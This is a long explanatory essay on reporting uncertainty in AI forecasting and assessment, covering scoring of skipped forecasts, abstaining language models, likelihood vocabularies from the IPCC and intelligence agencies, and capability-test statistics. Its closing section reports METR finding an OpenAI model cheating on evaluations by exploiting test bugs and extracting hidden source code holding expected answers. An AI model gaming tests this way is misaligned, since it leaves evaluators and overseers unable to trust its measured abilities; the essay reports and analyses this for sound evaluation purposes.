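Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, scores forecasters relative to the crowd. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, the site subtracts the median Brier score from the forecaster's own and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. A skipped question scores 0, the same as matching the median. Forecasters can't delete a forecast, so they can't turn an answered question into a skipped one when they expect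 a bad score.

Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the crowd's average forecast scores better than skipping if the site compares people with the crowd's mean score. Suppose two people say 20% and 60%. Someone who copies their average, 40%, scores 0.08 better than the pair's mean score whether or not the event happens. The proof doesn't apply to GJ Open, which compares people with the median score. On a yes-or-no question, the person with the median forecast also has the median score, so copying that forecast earns 0, the same as skipping.

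The weighting by days creates a worse problem. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question resolves as "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the whole question. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52. Leaving out a factor of 2, the expected score from an early forecast *p* is

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*²,

which is lowest, and so best, at *p* = 74%. The forecaster should report 74% while believing 10%, then drop to 0% after two weeks. Questions about sudden AI announcements often have this shape.

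Metaculus had the opposite problem in 2021, when its points system rewarded people for answering as many questions as possible. Either Sempere or Lawsen (the paper doesn't say which), then one of the site's top 50 forecasters, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by just copying the community median. One defence is to hide the median at first. Metaculus's worked example for an older tournament includes a bot that copies the median, and it can't forecast for the first two days because no median is visible yet.

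Researchers who test AI forecasters often require them to answer every question. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) give AI systems sets of 1,000 questions, some from prediction markets and forecasting sites and some generated from public datasets. They treat a missing forecast as an error by the model. They fill gaps on market questions with the crowd's forecast and gaps on dataset questions with 50%. They accept that using the crowd's forecast may look too generous, but they didn't want developers to gain an advantage by collecting those forecasts themselves.

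A developer whose model does worse than the crowd could therefore improve the model's score by leaving the market questions blank. Top models answered every question, so this loophole has mattered less than copying the crowd's forecasts. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a model on its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system able to look up that forecast can get a near-perfect score. Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in human forecasting, quotes the benchmark's managers in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* as saying that GPT-4.5, when its instructions included market forecasts, gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Paleka and colleagues would score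 systems on how much they improve on the crowd, so copying the crowd would gain nothing.

Organisers can also limit missing forecasts by contract. In *Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, Vitali and Pinson (2025) design a market for forecasts of quantities such as wind power. Each seller may miss only a fixed share of rounds, for example 10%. Sellers earn nothing for a missing forecast, and the market shifts weight to those who did submit.

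### Paying for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. A model that is only 5% sure of its answers would average 0.05 points per question by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, one model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

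They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* then expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above 0 exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. So *t* is the break-even confidence.

| Break-even confidence | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
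|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

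The rule suits questions with a right answer, but it needs changing for probability forecasts. Suppose a tournament gives everyone who skips a question a Brier score of 0.32. Forecasters will skip whenever they believe the probability is between 20% and 80%, so the organiser loses every 50% forecast, including those from people who have studied the question for months.

A better rule gives a skip the score of a default forecast, such as the historical frequency. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament whose default was equal probabilities for every option. If the default is *b* and the forecaster believes *q*, answering honestly improves her expected Brier score by 2(*q* − *b*)². So she has a reason to answer whenever she disagrees with the default, and she loses nothing by skipping otherwise. The gain is small for rare events, though. Someone who believes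 3% when the default is 1% expects to gain only 0.0008, so the organiser may need a logarithmic score or a larger prize.

### AI forecasters that abstain

Computer scientists call a system that can decline to answer a selective predictor. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines such a system's coverage as the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk as its average error on those questions. Neither figure means much alone. Suppose system A answers 100 questions with an average Brier score of 0.30, and system B answers only the 40 easiest and averages 0.12. If A averages 0.10 on the same 40, A is the better forecaster even though its overall score is worse.

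*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio et al., 2026) describes a system that withholds a forecast when it predicts an unusually large error. This lowers the average error but yields fewer forecasts. The system can learn when to abstain because time series supply many past forecasts and errors, which a system forecasting the arrival of AGI does not have.

Language models cannot yet reliably judge when to abstain, even on factual questions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly when given insufficient material, and that their stated confidence is unreliable. Training may help less than it seems to, because in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), models trained to abstain improved mostly by becoming better at answering. Developers can also ask a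 model the same question several times and have it abstain if the answers differ, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that this misses consistent mistakes. For example, a model that had learned a popular but mistaken view of AI timelines would repeat it every time and appear certain.

A benchmark that only requires an answer to every question can't show whether an AI forecaster can identify the questions it can't forecast well. Organisers could still collect a forecast on every question, but also ask the system to mark those it would have skipped if allowed. They could then compare its errors on the marked and unmarked questions.

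### What to publish

A report on a forecasting exercise should give, for each question:

- how many people were asked, and how many answered
- how many declined and why, separately from those who never replied
- how many answered exactly 50%, and what any follow-up showed
- the mean or median, with bounds for everyone asked and the assumption behind them
- for tournaments and benchmarks, the score for a skipped question and each forecaster's coverage.

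Questions that someone had no chance to answer belong in a separate count. Predico, a forecasting platform, doesn't count time slots without a forecasting session as gaps in a forecaster's record. Likewise, a survey should not count people as abstaining from a question it never showed them.

For the survey of 100 experts, the entry could be this short:

| | |
|---|---|
| Asked | 100 |
| Gave a number | 60 |
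| Declined: too little evidence | 14 |
| Declined: question unclear | 7 |
| Declined: employer forbids an answer | 4 |
| Never replied | 15 |
| Mean of the 60 answers | 10% |
| Bounds for all 100, with no assumptions | 6% to 46% |
| Bounds using the follow-up answers of the 25 who declined | 6% to 26% |
| Bounds if the 15 would also have said 20% or less | 6% to 14% |

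## Stating what is known and unknown in an assessment

A survey organiser can report missing answers in a table, but someone writing an assessment has to express most of the uncertainty in sentences. "AI could cause serious harm" might mean a 2% chance to one reader and a 60% chance to another. Climate scientists and intelligence agencies have spent years trying to standardise the wording of such statements, and people assessing AI can learn from their methods and mistakes.

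### How climate scientists grade a finding

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave its authors a common vocabulary. They separate confidence, which is how good the evidence for a finding is, from likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is. An author team works through four steps:

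1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of evidence count for more than many studies of the same data.

2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.

3. Combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings and stops.

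4. Give a probability if the evidence supports one. Confidence should normally be high or very high by this point, so a reader who sees "likely" with no confidence level can assume that it is at least high.

The team also publishes what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, which explains how the team got from the evidence to the rating. Without one, readers have to take a rating such as "medium confidence" on trust.

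Some AI findings would pass through these steps easily. The guidance allows an author to simply state a finding when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is for the finding that current systems sometimes invent facts. A claim that AI will double economic growth by 2040 would probably stop at step 3.

The IPCC uses "about as likely as not" for a probability between 33% and 66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use the term to mean that they don't know, which would be like answering 50% on a survey for lack of a view.

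They also ask authors to grade a cause and its effect separately. An author might have high confidence that a week without electricity would kill people, but very little evidence about whether an AI system will cause such a blackout. A single grade for "AI-caused blackouts will kill people" would hide that difference. They suggest that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

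### Choosing how precise to be

*Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) proposed a ladder with six levels of precision. The assessor starts at the most precise level and moves down only when they can't defend the current one. The examples below are invented answers to the question of how AI tools will affect the speed of AI research by 2030.

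| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | "The median is 1.8 times today's speed, and the full curve is in the appendix." |
| Bounds | "There is a 90% chance that it will be between 1.1 and 6 times today's speed." |
| Order of magnitude | "Research will be a few times faster, but not tens of times." |
| Expected direction | "Research will be faster, but we can't say by how much." |
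| Ambiguous direction | "There are good arguments that it will speed up and good arguments that it will slow down." |
| Effective ignorance | "None of the arguments we have found is good enough to support either answer." |

To stay at the top level, the assessor has to justify the 5th and 95th percentiles and the shape of the curve. If they can think of a process that would make the range much wider, they have to widen it. Bounds at those percentiles should turn out wrong about 10% of the time, so bounds that are never wrong are too wide. (They describe one distribution, unlike the sets of probabilities used in imprecise probability.)

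The two lowest levels, ambiguous direction and effective ignorance, are easy to confuse. People who study cyberattacks know a lot about how AI could help attackers find software flaws and help defenders fix them. If they can't tell which effect will be larger, the direction is ambiguous. Effective ignorance applies when even the arguments are poor.

Kandlikar and colleagues were responding partly to a chart in an earlier IPCC report, which showed how strongly different substances warm or cool the planet. Its vertical uncertainty lines were described as having no statistical basis and mostly following the spread of published values, but readers would naturally take them for bounds. A chart of published AGI timelines can mislead in the same way, because the spread of forecasts isn't a range that probably contains the true date.

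The IPCC guidance includes a similar ladder. It merges the bottom two levels and adds one for the probability of a single event.

Moving down the levels makes it harder to carry uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. An analyst can multiply the probabilities of successive steps, but not "expected direction" by "medium confidence". Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, raises this problem, complaining that people often invoke deep uncertainty to avoid quantifying anything. This is a good reason to try the top levels first, but multiplying invented numbers would only hide the problem.

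### The scales that intelligence agencies use

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms for likelihood. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Its current version appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

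| IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
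| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on both governments' scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" covers everything from 66% to certainty. This helps authors who can defend a lower limit but nothing more exact. The British ranges are approximate and have gaps, so no term covers 7%, 22% or exactly 50%.

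All three scales are too coarse for many of the risks that AI forecasters argue about. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both estimates are a "remote chance" on the British scale. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for the superforecasters' estimate. The IPCC's scale separates the two but puts 0.38% in the same category as one in a million. An assessor writing about small risks should give a numerical estimate.

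PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and "55%" would look too precise. It also warns analysts against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making one. But analysts may not use official scales. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework. The writer considers its ranges too fine for predicting human behaviour.

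The British and American governments both rate confidence separately from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, how to reduce it. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

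US intelligence agencies used confidence levels for years without a shared definition. NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper whose information ends in 2019, traces the problem to assessments such as the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which didn't explain the confidence levels it used. Congress then required agencies to express their uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels. Agencies wrote their own definitions, senior readers complained, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". If AI developers all report "moderate confidence" under their own private definitions, readers will learn just as little.

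### Why equal probabilities can deserve different confidence

Kandlikar and colleagues think likelihood and confidence should not appear together at all. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance of rain and then expresses low confidence in the forecast, listeners will wonder how anyone could be so sure about something they barely understand. NIU gives a similar example, in which an analyst says with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

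Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study intelligence analysis, have argued that two equal probabilities can deserve different confidence, and that analysts should say how far new information might move an estimate. Suppose a government has two estimates of 20% and will receive new evidence on both next month. The first is the chance that a chip factory will open late, based on the records of hundreds of factories. The second is the chance that an untried training method will let AI systems learn from experience on the job.

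| | Chance now | If the evidence points to "yes" | If it points to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory opens late | 20% | 22% (half the time) | 18% (half the time) |
| Training method works | 20% | 80% (one time in five) | 5% (four times in five) |

In each row the possible new estimates must average 20%, as they did for the silent developer. Suppose the government can prepare for either event, and preparing is worth the cost if the event's chance is above 10%. The government has no reason to wait for news about the factory, because it will want to prepare whatever the evidence shows. But there is an 80% chance that next month's trial will show that preparing for the training method isn't worth the cost, so it makes sense to wait for the result if the delay does little harm.

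The same averaging rule explains what is wrong with the rain forecast. If the chance of rain is 99%, there can be at most a 2% chance that new information will lower it to 50% or less, since a larger chance would pull the average below 99%. Low confidence contradicts a forecast that is so unlikely to change much. An estimate of 20% can have up to a 40% chance of rising to 50% or more, so it is compatible with low confidence. Kandlikar and colleagues are therefore right about extreme probabilities but wrong to extend the objection to every likelihood.

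A weak estimate can also look stable because nobody expects new evidence. For example, a guess about extinction by 2100 may stay the same for ten years. So an assessor should state what evidence could change the estimate and when it might arrive, and still rate the evidence that exists now.

### How readers take these statements

*Communiquer sur l'incertitude* (Patt and Dessai, 2005) reports surveys of climate experts and university students, which suggested that the IPCC's wording at the time left room for biased and inconsistent interpretations. For example, people may interpret a word like "unlikely" according to how bad the outcome would be. If an AI assessment uses "unlikely" for both a delayed product and human extinction, readers may not give the word the same meaning in both cases.

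The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers tend to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, and that printing the numerical range beside the term helps. Assessments can easily do this by writing "very unlikely (0–10%)" instead of "very unlikely".

Authors sometimes worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues, a numerical range around a statistic lowered trust in it only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more. Those statistics described existing facts, such as the number of unemployed people, so the result may not apply to forecasts of AGI.

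Readers may find disagreement harder to accept than vagueness. Kandlikar and colleagues cite research in which people liked sources better and found them more credible when the sources agreed on a vague answer than when they gave precise but conflicting answers. A committee may therefore be tempted to replace "half of us think 2% and half think 30%" with "we agree that the risk is uncertain". The second version leaves out the split between 2% and 30%, which is the most useful information the committee has.

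People tend to give an event a higher probability when someone breaks it down into specific ways it could happen. An assessment may therefore make an AI catastrophe seem more probable if it describes five routes to one in detail but covers all the ways of avoiding one with the word "otherwise".

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt policies that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

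One strength of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues is that each section ends its review of the research with specific gaps in the evidence. For progress to 2030, they explain that researchers can't reliably predict when a capability will appear, know little about the practical limits on growth, and have hardly any data on what happens when AI automates AI research. They add that even a perfect forecast of test scores wouldn't reveal real-world effects, because nobody understands well how the two are related.

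Their statements of likelihood are less exact. The executive summary, introduction and forecasts to 2030 use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without giving them numerical ranges. A reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95% in the prediction that AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks, or in the estimate that current adoption "likely" remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The phrase "experts disagree" is also common, often with the main arguments but usually without any indication of how many experts are on each side.

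For 2030 there are four scenarios, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
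| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's Law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. The set covers almost everything that could happen, so it can hardly turn out to be wrong. A government can still use the scenarios to check whether its plans would work in each one, and the RAND review's triggers for reassessment could show which one is happening. But a minister who can fund only one programme would want to know whether the fourth scenario has a 3% or a 30% chance. If the contributors couldn't agree, they could have published the spread of their individual estimates.

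### Rewriting one finding

Bengio and colleagues describe whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development as "unclear" in their heading, but they also report numbers from a pilot study. Forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI will progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" for a future in which AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. The description of the study matches METR's pilot survey of 18 people.

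The finding could read like this:

> AI is unlikely to triple the pace of AI progress over the next few years. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. We have low confidence in these figures because they come from a pilot survey of 18 people and there is very little direct evidence about AI automating its own development. In tests of research engineering, AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks and worse on eight-hour tasks, but the tests leave out vague goals and long waits for experimental results. People who expect rapid acceleration think each improvement in AI will help produce the next one. Others expect slow experiments and the need for human supervision to limit the effect. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%. We would also reconsider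 if algorithms became more than six times as efficient in a year, the top of the current range of estimates. This judgement uses evidence published before December 2025.

The third sentence of the rewrite gives the confidence level on its own, as ODNI requires. IPCC authors, however, would not give a likelihood of their own, because the evidence is too limited. They could still report what the forecasters said, but they would remove "unlikely" from the first sentence and rate the evidence as limited. The phrase "the next few years" is also vague and should be replaced with the end date from the survey question.

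The conditional figure shows that the superforecasters expect they would still think a tripling improbable even after seeing AI do better than people on month-long research projects. Someone who considers such a result decisive now has a specific disagreement to argue about, which they could not have found in the statement that "experts disagree."

The date of an assessment matters because the evidence changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting about 2.5 hours with a 50% success rate. By May 2026, METR had put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This increase is a reason to ask the forecasters again, though it doesn't show that AI research has tripled in speed.

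### Writing a useful "we cannot say"

Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody knows. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an assessor should first try every level of the ladder. Here is an empty statement about the computing power that companies will use to train AI after 2030:

> The future growth of AI computing power is highly uncertain. More research is needed, and policymakers should monitor developments closely.

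An author could have written this before reading any evidence, and could reuse it for robots or batteries by changing two words. It also gives no hint of what to monitor. Using the evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected, the author could write:

> We cannot say whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models will keep growing about fivefold a year after 2030. Until then, chip production and electricity should be sufficient if companies keep investing. The main unknown is whether companies will keep paying for larger training runs. The largest runs cost about $500 million in computing, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies may cut back if their revenue doesn't grow enough to cover this. If they made large cuts in spending on data centres, we would expect slower growth, possibly before 2030. Forecasts that extend beyond 2030 should give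 one result for continued growth and another for a slowdown.

The second version expresses just as much uncertainty about the years after 2030, but it separates the period the evidence covers from the period it doesn't. A critic could also show that it is wrong, for example by finding an electricity shortage in 2028. A forecaster using it knows to produce two forecasts and watch what companies spend.

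## Reporting capability tests that do not settle the question

An assessor can use tests rather than forecasts to learn what an AI system can do today, but the results may not settle the question. Suppose a developer asks a system to break into a simulated company network, and it fails in all 20 attempts. Those failures are evidence that the system can't do it, but they don't prove it.

### How much zero successes rule out

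If the system has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time, so 20 straight failures are weak evidence against a 5% success rate. A system that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all 20 less than 0.1% of the time.

By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves

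(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 attempts, this upper bound is 13.9%. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*. This follows from taking logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and from ln(1 − *p*) being close to −*p* for small *p*.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

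A success rate of 14% is high if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, ten attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one success. If the true rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who worry about persistent attackers therefore need to make far more attempts than they expect an attacker to make.

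The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. The developer's 20 attempts might be five runs on each of four networks. If the system either always or never succeeds on a given network, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 53%, the same as for four attempts. Real systems behave partly like this. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, and failed every time on another third.

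The attempts must also represent the situation people care about. If the simulated networks are better defended than most real ones, the system could succeed against real companies much more than 14% of the time.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Even a perfect sample shows only how the system performs with a particular prompt, set of tools and computing budget. A genuine success shows that the system has the capability, but a system that fails might still succeed with a better set-up. The best result so far is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do.

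The set-up of a test can greatly affect the score, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. An assessor with only the first score would have reported a large gap between Astra and human testers, who solve essentially all the environments.

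Repeating a test can't make up for a poor set-up. Suppose an assessor gives a 30% chance that a system could do a task half the time with the right prompts and tools. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that her team has missed the right approach, in which case even a capable system would always fail. After 20 failures, she should believe

P(capable | 20 failures) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

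(This ignores the one-in-a-million chance that a capable system with a good set-up fails 20 times.) A thousand more failures would leave the answer at 8%. If she instead spent the money on better tools that halved the chance of a poor set-up, 20 failures would lower the answer to 4%.

METR tries to reduce this problem by adjusting its agent software on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. After the test, it checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish.

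Apparent successes also need checking. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

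A different kind of test measures how much an AI system helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other could use only the internet.

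The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model after the trial to combine the evidence from all five tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Typical task, from the later model | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

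(The matching upper limits are a coincidence.)

The trial does not show that AI gave the novices no help, because only nine people finished the core sequence and a real effect could easily have been missed. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were also too high. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

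The trial didn't prove a 1.4-fold uplift either. The interval for that estimate includes 0.74, which would mean that AI made success about a quarter less likely, and the model gives a 14.5% chance that AI doesn't help on a typical task. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the main result was inconclusive, but they used a standard method to select the model and checked that alternatives gave broadly similar overall estimates.

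Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

The data allow a conclusion like this:

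> In a randomised trial of 153 novices in mid-2025, we could not tell whether AI models changed the chance of completing a three-task laboratory sequence (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). So few people finished that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of three quarters to a 2.6-fold rise. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures. An analysis chosen after the trial suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). These figures apply to inexperienced users of the models available between June and August 2025.

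The abstract by Hong and colleagues makes the slightly stronger claim that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, although the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase.

The dates matter because the trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 only became available in August, with about two weeks left. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which newer ones may do less often. The participants also weren't skilled at using the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from leading models.

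Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in the real world. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and the models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. So the models' age alone does not show that the true risk is higher than the trial suggests.

### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the model runs.

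METR first times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Then it gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

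METR can locate *h* accurately only if it has tasks on both sides of it. Suppose a model completes 90% of four-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are five that take 16 hours. Fitting the curve to those two points gives very different horizons, depending on one or two tasks:

| 16-hour tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 13 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 22 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 171 hours |

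METR's real calculation uses many more tasks, but few long ones. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This is the right way to report a result at the test's ceiling, because Mythos might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and "16 hours" alone would look like an estimate of its ability.

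Results became less precise before they reached the ceiling. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper bound was less than five times the lower. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the upper bound was about 13 times the lower. Because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had little evidence about the limit of its ability. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

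### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, a problem that longer tasks alone wouldn't have solved. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

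| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | |

These attempts are like missing answers in a survey, because nobody knows whether the model would have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives a lower and an upper bound. Leaving them out would be fair only if they were similar to the remaining attempts. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

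The right rule also depends on what the assessor wants to know. Finding a leaked answer shouldn't count when testing whether the model can do a programmer's job, but such cheating is evidence of ability when testing whether it can get around restrictions.

If METR had published only its usual figure, readers might have treated 40 hours, the top of its interval, as a sensible upper limit. That interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen how to count cheating, and changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20. By publishing all three figures and calling none of them robust, METR showed readers where most of the uncertainty came from and gave them no single number to quote as a record. The press seems to have understood, since The Decoder led with the cheating and Transformer ran the headline *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure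 it*.

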